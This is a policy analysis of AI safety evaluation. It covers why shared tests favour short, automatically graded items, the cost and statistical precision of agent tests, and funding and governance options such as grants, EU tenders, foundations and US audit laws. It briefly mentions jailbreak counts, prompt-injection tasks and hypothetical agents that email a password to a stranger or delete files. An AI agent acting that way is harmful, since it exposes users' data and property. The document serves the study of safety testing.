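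NIST's ARIA programme still exists, but its purpose seems to have changed. In March, NIST (2026) listed ARIA among its current work and said it provides resources for organisations to evaluate their own systems. NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations in September 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published a second round of results. NIST's newer testing programme, launched in July, goes back to testing models without users. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a closed environment in which models work on data they haven't seen, starting with image analysis.

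### Logs, incident reports and trials

Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose of a common medicine. Its usage logs could show how many people asked about the medicine and how many got the wrong dose, but not how many took that dose. An incident database might contain a news report about someone who went to hospital. A trial could show whether people with the chatbot choose the wrong dose more often than people with a printed leaflet.

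Conversation logs are the best source on how common something is. Yu and colleagues found well-known jailbreak patterns in 9,845 of about 1.04 million WildChat queries, a frequency that no laboratory exercise could have measured. But they searched only for known patterns, so the count would miss a new kind of jailbreak. Companies hold most of the logs, and users have good reasons not to want outsiders to read them. The people who share their conversations may be unusual. DelusionEval, for example, used conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, so it can show what such conversations look like but not how many users have them.

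Incident reports are valuable for discovering dangers that nobody had thought to test, because they start from a harm that has already happened. Only two of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review try to discover such dangers. But incident reports are poor evidence of how often a harm occurs, because a database counts the cases that reach it, not the millions of uneventful conversations. A rise in reports may mean more harm, more users or more journalists covering the subject. Gaikwad pointed out that the databases also depend heavily on English-language news. A report that someone talked to a chatbot before a suicide attempt can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

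Trials are the best way to establish a cause, because researchers assign the chatbot at random. But no ethics board would let them assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that they expected to do worse. Trials therefore suit mild harms and imaginary cases, while evidence on the worst outcomes has to come mostly from logs and incidents. It makes sense to identify a possible danger from an incident, check logs to see whether it is common, and then run a trial of some milder version to test whether the chatbot causes it.

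The trials described here also measure individuals, not institutions. If a clinic's staff gradually stop checking a chatbot's advice, the chatbot's logs may still look normal, so researchers would have to study the clinic itself. They could introduce the chatbot in some clinics before others, in random order, and count how many errors planted in practice cases the staff catch after a month and after a year. That would measure a change in the institution, but it would require many clinics and take at least a year.

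### Can such studies keep up with new models?

A model can easily go out of date before a study with people is finished. In ARIA's pilot, for example, public red teaming took place in autumn 2024, but NIST didn't publish its report until November 2025. By then, a buyer would have been choosing between newer models.

*Reality Check* (2025), which argues for more study of AI in use, points out that researchers can run field tests in a controlled environment before a release. These tests are also harder to cheat, because a developer can't easily predict what thousands of testers will type.

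Some human studies are also fairly quick to repeat. In the persuasion experiments, the slow parts were running a three-week tournament and finding and coaching champion debaters. A team testing a new model could reuse the platform and questions and recruit only new participants and a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues tested six models across their studies, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Their findings on the length and speed of replies may still apply after all six models are replaced, because they concern how people respond to information as well as what a particular model can do.

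None of this helps with an effect that takes a month or a year to appear. A developer under pressure from competitors is unlikely to hold back every minor update for a four-week trial. This is a good reason not to make every release wait for a trial, but trials are still worth running. Many people keep using similar products from one version to the next, so a finding about last year's chatbot can still be useful if researchers know what has changed. Developers would therefore have to record the features that trials have found to matter, such as the length of replies or the kind of voice, as well as the model's name.

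## Why shared testing favours short, automatically graded tests

Organisations that share a test usually want a program to grade it, and programs grade single answers more reliably than conversations or long runs. This is the best-supported explanation for the gaps in shared testing. Cost is also a factor in testing agents that work for hours, but it can't explain the lack of conversation tests, because a program can play the user and grade a hundred short conversations for less than a dollar. The need for members to agree and the reuse of old datasets mostly affect which harms a shared test covers. There is little direct evidence that sponsors have kept longer tests out.

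### Where the pattern holds

Public institutes run long tests when they work alone. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes cyber tests in which the latest models kept improving with budgets of more than 100 million tokens. By contrast, the Network's joint exercise on agents normally stopped each hacking attempt at 2.5 million tokens. AISI has also run persuasion experiments with thousands of people.

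Even the joint exercises only partly fit the pattern of short, automatically graded tests. In the second, a judge model graded single replies, but people checked its labels. The third tested agents. The Network's July 2026 guidance covers multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions, which testers often score against a list of criteria. It leaves out refusal tests, the format AILuminate uses.

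In AILuminate and most of the tests in the guidance, a program grades one answer at a time. Different people can also run these tests on one model after another, whereas each joint exercise happened once. The table lists six possible explanations and what we would expect to find if each were the main one.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Long tests cost too much | Richer organisations run longer tests, and cheap longer tests spread quickly |
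| A program has to grade the result | Shared tests reach a new area once judge models work well there |
| Many members have to agree | Shared tests leave out harms that members disagree about |
| Testers reuse existing datasets | Shared tests have the same gaps as the research literature, unless someone writes new items |
| Governments set the institutes' mandates | Institutes test the subjects their government assigned |
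| Sponsors and developers prefer easy tests | Shared tests avoid areas where sponsors' models do badly |

An institute's mandate explains its choice of subjects better than it explains the length of its tests, because a security mandate is a reason to run long tests.

### How many tasks a precise result needs

A pass rate is an estimate based on a sample of tasks. If the sample is random, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

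margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. The table uses a pass rate of 40%, close to the English result in the joint agent exercise.

| Number of tasks or prompts | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 156 (agent exercise, per language) | 7.7 points |
| 2,305 | 2.0 points |
| 12,000 (AILuminate's official set) | 0.9 points |
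| 24,000 (all AILuminate prompts) | 0.6 points |

In Seah and colleagues' exercise, a difference of 2 percentage points amounted to about three tasks, so they put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would have required about 2,305 tasks. Across nine languages and two models, they would have had to grade 41,490 trajectories instead of 2,808.

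How much precision a test needs depends on the decision. The two models' average pass rates were about 46% and 23%. With 156 tasks each, the margin of error on a gap like that is about 10 points, so the small test was enough to distinguish the two models, but not to show reliably that a model was 5 points safer in French than in Hindi.

AILuminate needs more precision because many chatbots rarely fail it and its grades are close together. If the reference system gives violating responses 2% of the time, a "Good" grade covers rates between 1% and 3%. Each hazard category has 1,000 official prompts, so a 2% rate has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, which just fits within that range. With 156 prompts, a 2% rate would be about three violations, and two more or two fewer would change the grade.

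More prompts would not correct the judges' mistakes, which Ghosh and colleagues consider a larger source of error than sampling. The large prompt set therefore makes the grades look more accurate than they are.

### What the runs and the people cost

Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 agent runs that cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. Those runs tested ability at coding, web browsing, science and customer service, but their price gives a rough idea of what 41,490 safety runs might cost. Writing the tasks and grading the results would cost more.

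*AgentSynth* (2025) reports that writing each task took about 4.4 hours for one earlier agent benchmark and about 17.1 hours for another. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) assumes that grading takes 15 minutes per conversation at $20 an hour, which is probably too low for a long trajectory in Telugu.

| Item | Assumption | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 2,305 tasks | 4.4 to 17.1 hours each, at $25 an hour | $254,000 to $985,000 |
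| Running 41,490 trajectories | $1.84 each | $76,000 |
| Grading them once by hand | 15 minutes each, at $20 an hour | $207,000 |

The total is between about $540,000 and $1.3 million, not including the cost of translating the tasks into eight more languages. This estimate is very rough. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that reported costs may not match what it costs to run an agent on a whole benchmark.

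Testers have a strong reason to automate their work, because most of this cost is labour and automation would save far more than cheaper computing would. *AgentSynth* describes a program that generates computer tasks for about $0.10 each, and a judge model could do the grading.

Computing also becomes expensive as tasks get longer. AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by roughly 1.6 to 2. Published costs rise similarly. The first two rows below come from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and the last two from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

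| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Cost of one pass | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve 500 software issues | $715 to $935 | $1.43 to $1.87 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Resolve 517 software issues, some involving images | $641 to $2,270 | $1.24 to $4.39 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | $73 |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 research papers | About $9,500 | $475 |

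*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 to run one agent through a more typical mix of eight benchmarks. Long simulations cost much more per run. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to test how agents adapt, one run cost about $50 with one relatively cheap model and $150 with another. At those prices, 41,490 runs would cost between $2.1 million and $6.2 million.

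Hugging Face's article estimates that running each task eight times would raise the cost of Kapoor and Stroebl's project from $40,000 to about $320,000. The same repetition would raise the cost of the 41,490 short trajectories to about $611,000, excluding grading.

A low token limit saves money but distorts the results, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. A safety test with a low limit could similarly pass an agent that would have done something harmful if the test had run longer.

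Comparing agents with people costs still more. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that agents cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks of the length where agents succeed half the time, so a human comparison could cost some 30 times as much as the agent's run. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) puts the cost of having one person attempt each of its 110 web tasks at $4,950, and reports no controlled human baseline. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and relied on estimates for the rest. Many safety tests don't need this comparison. For example, testers don't have to time a person on the same task to see that an agent emailed a password to a stranger.

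Researchers have found some ways to make testing cheaper, but these work best on short tests. According to Hugging Face's article, testers can cut the computing needed for a set of fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, they can cut it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

Shi and colleagues save money by stopping each run once software that has learned from earlier agents' records can confidently predict success or failure. This cut the number of steps by 13% to 26% and changed agents' measured success rates by only one or two percentage points on average. In one example, an agent fixed a software bug at step 23 of 45, and stopping there would have halved the cost. But in a safety test the remaining 22 steps matter just as much, because the agent might still delete someone's files while tidying up.

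Cost is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of long agent tests, and it fits with AISI, which has far more money than most of its partners, running the longest ones. But it doesn't explain why AILuminate has no conversations. The test in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* covers 108 conversations averaging 3.8 turns. Simulating the users and grading the results took 12 minutes and cost $0.17, compared with an estimated $540 for one round of human grading. The $0.17 excludes the cost of the chatbot's replies, but MLCommons already pays for 12,000 replies every time it grades a system.

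### Why a program has to grade the answer

A cheap judge model is useful only if people can trust its grades. Ghosh and colleagues accept that human graders usually give the best results, but they chose judge models for AILuminate because human grading doesn't scale and is hard to repeat exactly.

Single prompts are easier to judge than conversations. MLCommons knew every prompt in advance, so it could train judges for one narrow job. In a conversation, the user's later messages depend on the model's replies, so nobody could fully anticipate the exchanges when training a judge. The judge would also have to assess whether replies that were acceptable individually were bad when taken together.

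MLCommons' early work with images is good evidence that grading holds back new tests. In a pilot study, testers paired pictures with questions, such as a bottle of bleach with "Should I drink this?", and people graded the replies. MLCommons tried several automatic graders, but none accurately reproduced the human grades. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that larger benchmarks of this kind would need better automatic graders. Some models had given safe replies only because they misunderstood the question, which a safe-or-unsafe label would not show.

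The same obstacle appears in other areas. MLCommons has too few reliable judges for African languages, and in the joint exercises judge models disagreed with people more often about agents than about chatbots. Shared tests are missing or still experimental in all these areas, which fits this explanation.

Automatic grading doesn't always require a short test. A program can easily check whether an agent has taken over a simulated network, even if the task would take a person 20 hours. PaperBench uses a judge model to grade attempts to replicate research papers, but this required writing 8,316 separate criteria for 20 papers. Grading costs about $66 per paper with a small judge model and would cost about $830 with a larger one.

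Automatic grading therefore favours tasks with a clear result, whether the tasks are long or short. It works much less well for harms that have no clear result, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. The Network's warning about "selection pressure" towards what machines can score applies most strongly to these harms.

AILuminate passes medical, legal and financial advice that carries a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct. This rule looks like an example of this pressure, though automation can't be the only reason for it, since the human raters follow it too. Ordinary raters can recognise a disclaimer, but they would need a doctor to tell them whether a dose was right.

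### Agreement and old datasets

AILuminate's working group decides by consensus. It applies the same safety rules in every country, an approach Ghosh and colleagues call "common-denominator". They also wanted definitions simple enough for industry, universities and civil society to adopt.

This encourages a group to start with harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as a chatbot helping with child abuse or nerve gas. Members have more trouble agreeing on sexual content, which some products offer deliberately, so AILuminate lets organisations leave that category out. The group that later worked on bias covered only gender to keep the task manageable.

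After annotators disagreed in the joint agent exercise, Seah and colleagues recommend settling ambiguous cases, such as whether unblocking a website is harmful, before the test begins. This will probably take longer as more countries take part, and dropping the disputed tasks is an easy way to avoid the delay.

The need for agreement only weakly explains why shared tests are short. People who agree that a chatbot shouldn't explain how to build a bomb in its first reply presumably think it shouldn't do so in its tenth either. A longer test does give them more to disagree about, such as how the simulated user should behave and whether an agent fails if it starts a harmful task and then stops.

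The reuse of old datasets also explains only part of the preference for short, automatically graded tests. The organisers adapted chatbot tests for the agent exercise by changing requests for instructions ("how can I do this") into requests for action ("do this for me"). Seah and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of publicly available safety tests for agents. In their list of sources, however, only four tasks come from a benchmark of conversational questions. Most came from existing agent benchmarks, and Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones.

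Reuse had a clearer effect on realism. One group of 18 tasks originally required an agent to use websites, but the organisers replaced the websites with simulated tools. They also had to combine benchmarks that inserted malicious instructions in different ways, which made it harder to compare results for fraud with results for leaks of private information.

The Network's guidance gives testers further reasons to reuse old tests. It is for people using existing evaluations, and suggests checking whether others have published results on the same benchmark. Comparing scores makes them easier to interpret, but this advice favours familiar tests over better ones that nobody has used yet. Solanke cites AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that has more than 2,600 citations although its paper remains an unreviewed preprint.

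MLCommons paid suppliers to write new prompts for AILuminate and could have commissioned conversations at the same time, so the shortage of existing datasets can't have forced its choice of single prompts.

### What sponsors and developers want

Large developers help design AILuminate, and companies that sponsored the effort could choose whether to include their systems in the first published results, so a sponsor that expected a poor grade could have stayed out. MLCommons included systems from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI regardless, because it considered those companies to be of the greatest public interest.

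The grading scale is also lenient in that the two small, fairly open systems that set the reference always receive at least "Good", even if both are quite unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues say this bases grades on what current technology can achieve. It also means developers never face a scale on which every system fails.

Neither arrangement shows that sponsors prevented longer tests, because MLCommons could grade conversations on the same relative scale and offer sponsors the same choice. MLCommons also has rules that work against developers' interests. It discourages changes that raise a score without making a system safer, and it can permanently ban a system that breaks the rules.

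A developer whose chatbot does badly in long conversations might prefer that nobody publish a comparison, but one that has fixed the problem would benefit from it. OpenAI has already built its own test of long conversations about self-harm, so at least one large developer thinks such tests are worth building.

Developers also have a practical reason to prefer short tests. According to Shi and colleagues, a team may run a benchmark dozens of times while it adjusts an agent, and a test that takes minutes is much more convenient than one that takes days. A wish to avoid embarrassment would produce the same preference. Records of the proposals that the working group rejected, with the reasons, would help to distinguish the two motives. So would an offer from someone else to pay for a long test, because a developer that still objected could no longer blame the cost.

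### What more money would change

A precise agent test, estimated to cost $540,000 to $1.3 million, would take between 5% and 13% of the US centre's reported annual budget of $10 million. It would take less than 2% of the British institute's budget, which is about eight times as large. Ten members sharing the cost could afford such a test, though probably not for every new model.

More money would help with some of the obstacles. It could pay for new tasks, repeated runs, higher token limits and native speakers to check the results. It could also let testers stop relying on old datasets, although they could then no longer compare new scores with earlier ones.

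Spending money on better judge models is less certain to help. Developers could train and check the models on more human labels, but people who read the same trajectory sometimes reach different verdicts. Paying five annotators instead of one would show how often they disagree, but not who is right. For images and long conversations, nobody yet knows how much human labelling an automatic grader needs to be good enough.

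More funding would do little to resolve disagreement over what counts as harm, and it wouldn't change an institute's mandate. A larger contribution from developers could also increase any influence they already have. If an effect on users takes a month to appear, more funding can't make it appear sooner.

### The case for a cheap minimum

Short tests would be worth keeping even if long ones became affordable. Ghosh and colleagues describe their standard for most hazards as a minimum and expect some developers to be stricter. A chatbot that gives bomb-making instructions in reply to a direct question has a serious problem, whatever it does in longer conversations. A developer can use short tests to check for such failures after every update and fix them before release.

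Short tests are also the most practical way to measure rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 0.1% of the time, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. At $1.84 each, those runs would cost about $5,500. At *FutureSim*'s prices of $50 to $150 each, they would cost $150,000 to $450,000. Long tests are better suited to finding common failures, and current agents still have many.

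A safety test that is shrunk too far can miss rare failures. A hundred well-chosen questions may be enough to rank models by ability, but a chatbot that fails one prompt in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of passing all 100 prompts in a random sample.

The defence is weaker when people treat the minimum as a complete assessment. MLCommons gives each system a single overall grade to help non-specialists answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release or buy it. A "Poor" grade may be enough to reject a system, but a buyer who plans to let it handle refunds or talk to lonely teenagers would also need evidence from those uses before choosing it.

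## Who could pay for the missing tests, and who would decide

Governments already pay for some of the missing work, mainly on agents and on AI's effects on society, while foundations and companies have supported tests in African languages. Most of this money runs out within a few years, and funders usually have a large say in what the tests cover. Audit laws could provide steadier funding, but the new ones in Illinois and California don't appear to require tests in any of the four neglected areas.

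### Why each party waits for another to pay

A published test is a public good, so people can use it whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a test of long conversations would cost $1 million to build and be worth $200,000 to each of ten developers. Together they would gain $2 million, so the test is worth building. But no developer would build it alone, and each would do best if the other nine paid.

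Even that $2 million leaves out the people who use the chatbots. A teenager who talks to a chatbot every night has an interest in the test but is not at the meeting. Speakers of Hausa may bring a developer little revenue, so what the developer would pay for a Hausa test is a poor measure of how much the test would help them.

Confidential tests partly avoid this problem. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts secret, so it could refuse to grade a system whose developer hasn't paid. But once it publishes a grade, every buyer and competitor can read it for free.

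Maintaining a benchmark is harder to fund than launching one. A new benchmark brings its creators a paper and some publicity, but replacing leaked prompts two years later brings them neither. Solanke found that 96 of 195 safety benchmarks had stale datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. Solanke wants upkeep to count toward a benchmark's quality. The estimate of $540,000 to $1.3 million for a precise agent test covers only one round of testing, and the next generation of models would need another.

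### Paying for a test and controlling it

More money wouldn't necessarily give the people affected by a test any control over it. Adan and colleagues examine this problem with a framework called PAAI, which stands for power, access, adequacy and independence:

- **Power** covers both design authority over the test and infrastructure authority over the resources it needs.
- **Access** covers the terms on which evaluators get those resources, such as who is eligible and for how long.
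- **Adequacy** is whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the system.
- **Independence** is whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and repeat the work without anyone's permission.

They applied the framework to twelve African projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Three researchers coded each project from public documents and settled disagreements by discussion.

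| Project | What it relied on | Control of design | Control of infrastructure | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network's language exercise | Singapore's testing platform | External | External | None |
| Kenya's part in the Network's agent exercise | Singapore's testing platform | Shared | External | Minimal |
| Medical bias study, Georgia Tech and Google Research | Published African medical knowledge | External | External | Not assessed |
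| Fetal ultrasound study, University of Barcelona | Scans from five African countries | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura, a test in six languages | Free credits from OpenAI | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench, a test in 64 languages | Google and OpenAI credits | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench, a test in 17 languages | Five short-term sources | African | External | Partial |
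| Critique of OpenAI's HealthBench, Qhala | Public documents | African | None used | Critique only |
| Review of AI in African universities, Rwanda | Published studies | African | None used | Analysis only |
| InkubaLM, a small language model, Lelapa AI | Microsoft credits | African | Partial | Partial |
| Speech recognition study, Sunbird AI | Hewlett Foundation grant | African | African | High |
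| SAfriSenti, a study of sentiment in tweets | University computers, paid cloud services, volunteers | African | African | High |

Adan and colleagues call the first four projects extractive collaboration, because African participants supplied labour or data for work that others controlled. They call the next five dependent innovation, because an African team led the design but would need someone else's resources to run or continue the project. They call the last three constrained independence. No team that controlled only the design achieved more than partial independence.

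Highly independent research needn't be expensive. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, and SAfriSenti had no outside funding. But both projects measured ability rather than safety, and used models that the teams could train or adapt themselves. A team that wants to test ChatGPT in Hausa depends on OpenAI for access, no matter who funds the work.

Adan and colleagues code grant money as the team's own because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the project. But the foundation still decides whom to fund and whether to renew, so a team that needs another grant may be somewhat less independent than the table suggests.

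### Who did what in the Network's exercises

To find out whether this pattern was specific to Africa, Adan and colleagues also coded the roles of all ten Network members in the three joint testing exercises. The table shows each member's recorded role in each exercise. "Led" means the member led all or part of the exercise, and "support" means work such as translation, annotation or analysis. The report on the first exercise lists only its three leaders.

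| Member | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Support | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led and ran models | Support |
| Australia | Not recorded | Designed new parts and ran models | Designed new parts and ran models |
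| France | Not recorded | Designed new parts | Designed new parts and ran models |
| South Korea | Not recorded | Support | Designed new parts and ran models |
| European Union | Not recorded | Support | Ran models |
| Canada | Not recorded | Support | Support |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Support | Designed new parts |

Whoever led an exercise also ran models in it. The EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed, which none of the African projects did.

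Kenya's role grew between the second exercise and the third. In the language exercise, its institute annotated the Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis of them. In the agent exercise, it also built ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools they needed. France was the only other member to contribute new tasks without leading part of the exercise. Of the four members that contributed substantially to the design without leading, only Kenya has no record of running models.

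This division of work may have made scoring errors harder to find and fix. In most risk categories, judge models in the agent exercise disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's annotators were well placed to notice the problem in Kiswahili, but the scoring system belonged to Singapore. India isn't a member, so no Indian institute could check Telugu or Hindi. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of work caused the errors.

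The paper turns its framework into conditions that anyone can check against the published record of a shared test, and applies them to Kenya's part in the agent exercise.

| Condition | Did Kenya's role meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each participant leads at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its scoring | Partly: it wrote tasks but didn't set the scoring |
| Each participant gets models and computing directly | No: the tests ran on the leader's platform |
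| Written terms give access for several years | The public record doesn't show it |
| Tasks reflect local risks, and someone checks the judges in each language | Partly: the tasks were local, but the judges were unreliable |
| Participants can publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly: Kenyan staff were co-authors, with no documented right to repeat the test |

Good terms for one project are not enough to keep the work going after it ends. All twelve African projects relied on time-limited resources, and none had all three of a permanent team, its own computing and a mandate of several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate but no documented computing of its own. Adan and colleagues therefore want governments and international bodies to fund institutions for several years at a time, and developers to offer renewable access to their models.

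Something marked "not documented" may still have happened, because reports tend to describe the leaders' work most fully. But the conditions are still useful for comparing the main ways to pay for tests.

### Membership fees and sponsorship

Under this arrangement, companies support a consortium, such as MLCommons, that builds and runs the test. Ghosh and colleagues say MLCommons's board balances academia, small companies and large ones. Anyone can join the working group that designs its AILuminate test, but contractors make most of the decisions about business and infrastructure. A volunteer can therefore influence which hazards the test covers without having much say over its budget.

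Ghosh and colleagues argue that a consortium can keep improving a benchmark for longer than academics could alone. MLCommons has kept working on AILuminate since its launch. But open membership favours people whose employers let them spend time on the work. A large developer can spare an engineer for a weekly meeting more easily than a Kenyan charity can.

This funding model works best for tests that sponsors' customers want, such as checking whether an agent can safely issue refunds. It works much less well for testing harms that no customer will pay to avoid, and a sponsor can leave when its priorities change.

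Some companies sponsor tests by giving researchers free computing or model access. The programmes that Adan and colleagues examined in December 2025 were all tied to a project or a fixed amount of credit, and none renewed automatically. Amazon's research credits ran for 12 months at a time. None of the commercial programmes had made public its rules on what researchers could publish, so a team couldn't know how its sponsor would react to embarrassing results.

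OpenAI gave Uhura's team free credits to test its models, and several of the team's members worked for OpenAI. The team published independently, but losing access would have stopped the work. Free credits are a cheap way to start a language test, but they give testers little control and little assurance that they can continue.

### Government grants

Grants let researchers propose their own questions, although the government chooses among the proposals. The UK institute's Systemic Safety Grants are the best match for the missing studies of people and institutions. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 projects with grants of up to £200,000 each. They include projects on overseeing language models in clinical care, the safety of agents that operate computers, and how to investigate AI incidents. None of the 20 titles mentions long conversations or low-resource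 languages.

More than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. The programme started with £4 million and was due to grow to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The initial £4 million would have covered twenty maximum-size grants.

The institute expected the projects to produce results over the following 12 months. A team could build a test or interview nurses in that time, but could hardly find out whether a clinic's staff gradually stop checking a chatbot's advice.

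The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*. It gives universities and non-profits in the UK and abroad between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. According to its *Grants* page, the institute seeks research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", which is a sensible rule for a public good. But the fund prioritises security risks such as cyberattacks and misuse, and the institute's researchers help shortlisted applicants revise their proposals.

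The fund also normally pays monthly in arrears, after applicants report on their progress. Even if a small group of Hausa speakers wrote the best proposal, it might not be able to wait for the money as a university can.

### Government tenders

In a tender, the government decides what it wants and invites suppliers to bid. Most of the UK institute's purchases fit its security mandate. One notice on Find a Tender, the UK's procurement site, offered £950,000 for evaluations of what models can do in chemistry and biology. Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration* lists a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund that buys outside tests of dangerous capabilities.

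A larger contract could help maintain the tests. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records an award of £10.5 million before tax to the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The contract includes research on how to evaluate AI systems, especially highly capable ones. That seems broad enough to include better judge models or tests of long conversations, and a permanent laboratory could keep a test running after the researchers who built it had moved on.

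The European Commission has gone further by putting two of the neglected areas into one tender, worth €9.08 million in total according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, breaks this down into six lots. SamuelK works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, but the lot values add up to the same total.

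| Lot | Value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million | 22% |
| Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | 12% |

The sociotechnical lot covers discrimination, free speech and effects on health that appear when many people use AI. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, won the contract with several partners, including the Dutch research organisation TNO. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) says the project began in January 2026 and will run until the end of 2028. If the contract is worth the full €1.2 million, it provides about €400,000 a year, which would pay for a small team and perhaps a modest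 trial, but not for regular studies of every major model.

The agent lot pays for software, cloud computing and a method for running complex tests. These should make long tests easier to run, but somebody still has to write the tasks.

The European Commission could act on the results, because the EU's AI Act lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model. Its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, says that the new evaluation tools will be "private to the Commission". Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but it also stops Kenya's institute or a hospital from using the tests. The Commission could share the tests with other institutes in confidence and keep most of the benefit of secrecy.

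SamuelK complains that such contracts usually go to consultants who know the paperwork better than the subject. The awards only partly support this. Technopolis is a consultancy, but FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, leads the team for the first lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SamuelK also advises organisations with fewer than 15 people to bid with a partner, so a small language group would probably join as a junior member.

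A tender can give researchers several years of funding and access to a regulator, but it limits their control because the buyer chooses the subjects and may keep the results.

### Philanthropy

Foundations don't need to please customers or follow a security mandate, so they are well suited to pay for work that companies and governments neglect, such as tests in low-resource languages and long studies of loneliness or dependence.

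Foundations can also offer good terms. In Adan and colleagues' comparison, the Hewlett Foundation could fund work for several years and generally let academics publish freely. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, required open data and public results. That rule works well for most research but is awkward for a safety test, because developers could train on the published questions. A foundation supporting shared testing might instead require that the method and scores be public and the official prompts stay secret.

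Philanthropy's main weakness is a lack of continuity. IrokoBench, a single benchmark, needed a dataset grant, another research grant, computing credits and two company access programmes. Each had its own application, and none guaranteed money for updating the benchmark. Foundations also aren't always separate from the AI industry. Google's charitable arm, for example, was one of the Lacuna Fund's backers.

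A foundation grant would give a group like Tattle or Masakhane more freedom to choose its own questions than an MLCommons contract would. To meet the other conditions, the group would still need access to the models and a second grant when the first ran out.

### Audits that developers pay for

Illinois will make large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, pay for outside checks. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its duties, including the audits, don't start until 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the act borrows many of its duties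 from laws in California and New York, but Skadden notes that those states don't require such audits.

The act is mainly about catastrophic risk. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), each developer must publish a plan that covers how it assesses and reduces such risks, its cybersecurity, and the dangers of using its own models internally. A test of long-running agents could easily fit under internal use. Weeks of bad advice to a lonely user, or a wrong medication dose given in Hausa, probably wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

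Nothing in that summary requires a particular kind of test. The auditor checks whether a developer has complied, so a testing plan that included no long conversations could presumably pass if it met the act's requirements.

California took a different approach in two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), SB 813 creates rules for "independent verification organizations", which can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The laws seem to organise the market for audits without requiring auditors to test languages, conversations or effects on users.

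Later that month, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These terms don't specify which tests the auditor should use.

A big advantage of audits over grants is that demand for them recurs every year. A legislature could require auditors to include an approved shared test of long conversations. This is only a proposal, but it would turn an existing duty into regular income for whoever maintained the test.

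A developer might choose an auditor who is easy to please. California's register may help, because an auditor who breaks the standards would have something to lose. The Illinois act also sets rules for access and for publishing audit results, so audits could do fairly well on those conditions. But they give affected communities little control, because a Kenyan institute has no role unless the developer or its auditor hires it.

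### A levy under an independent body

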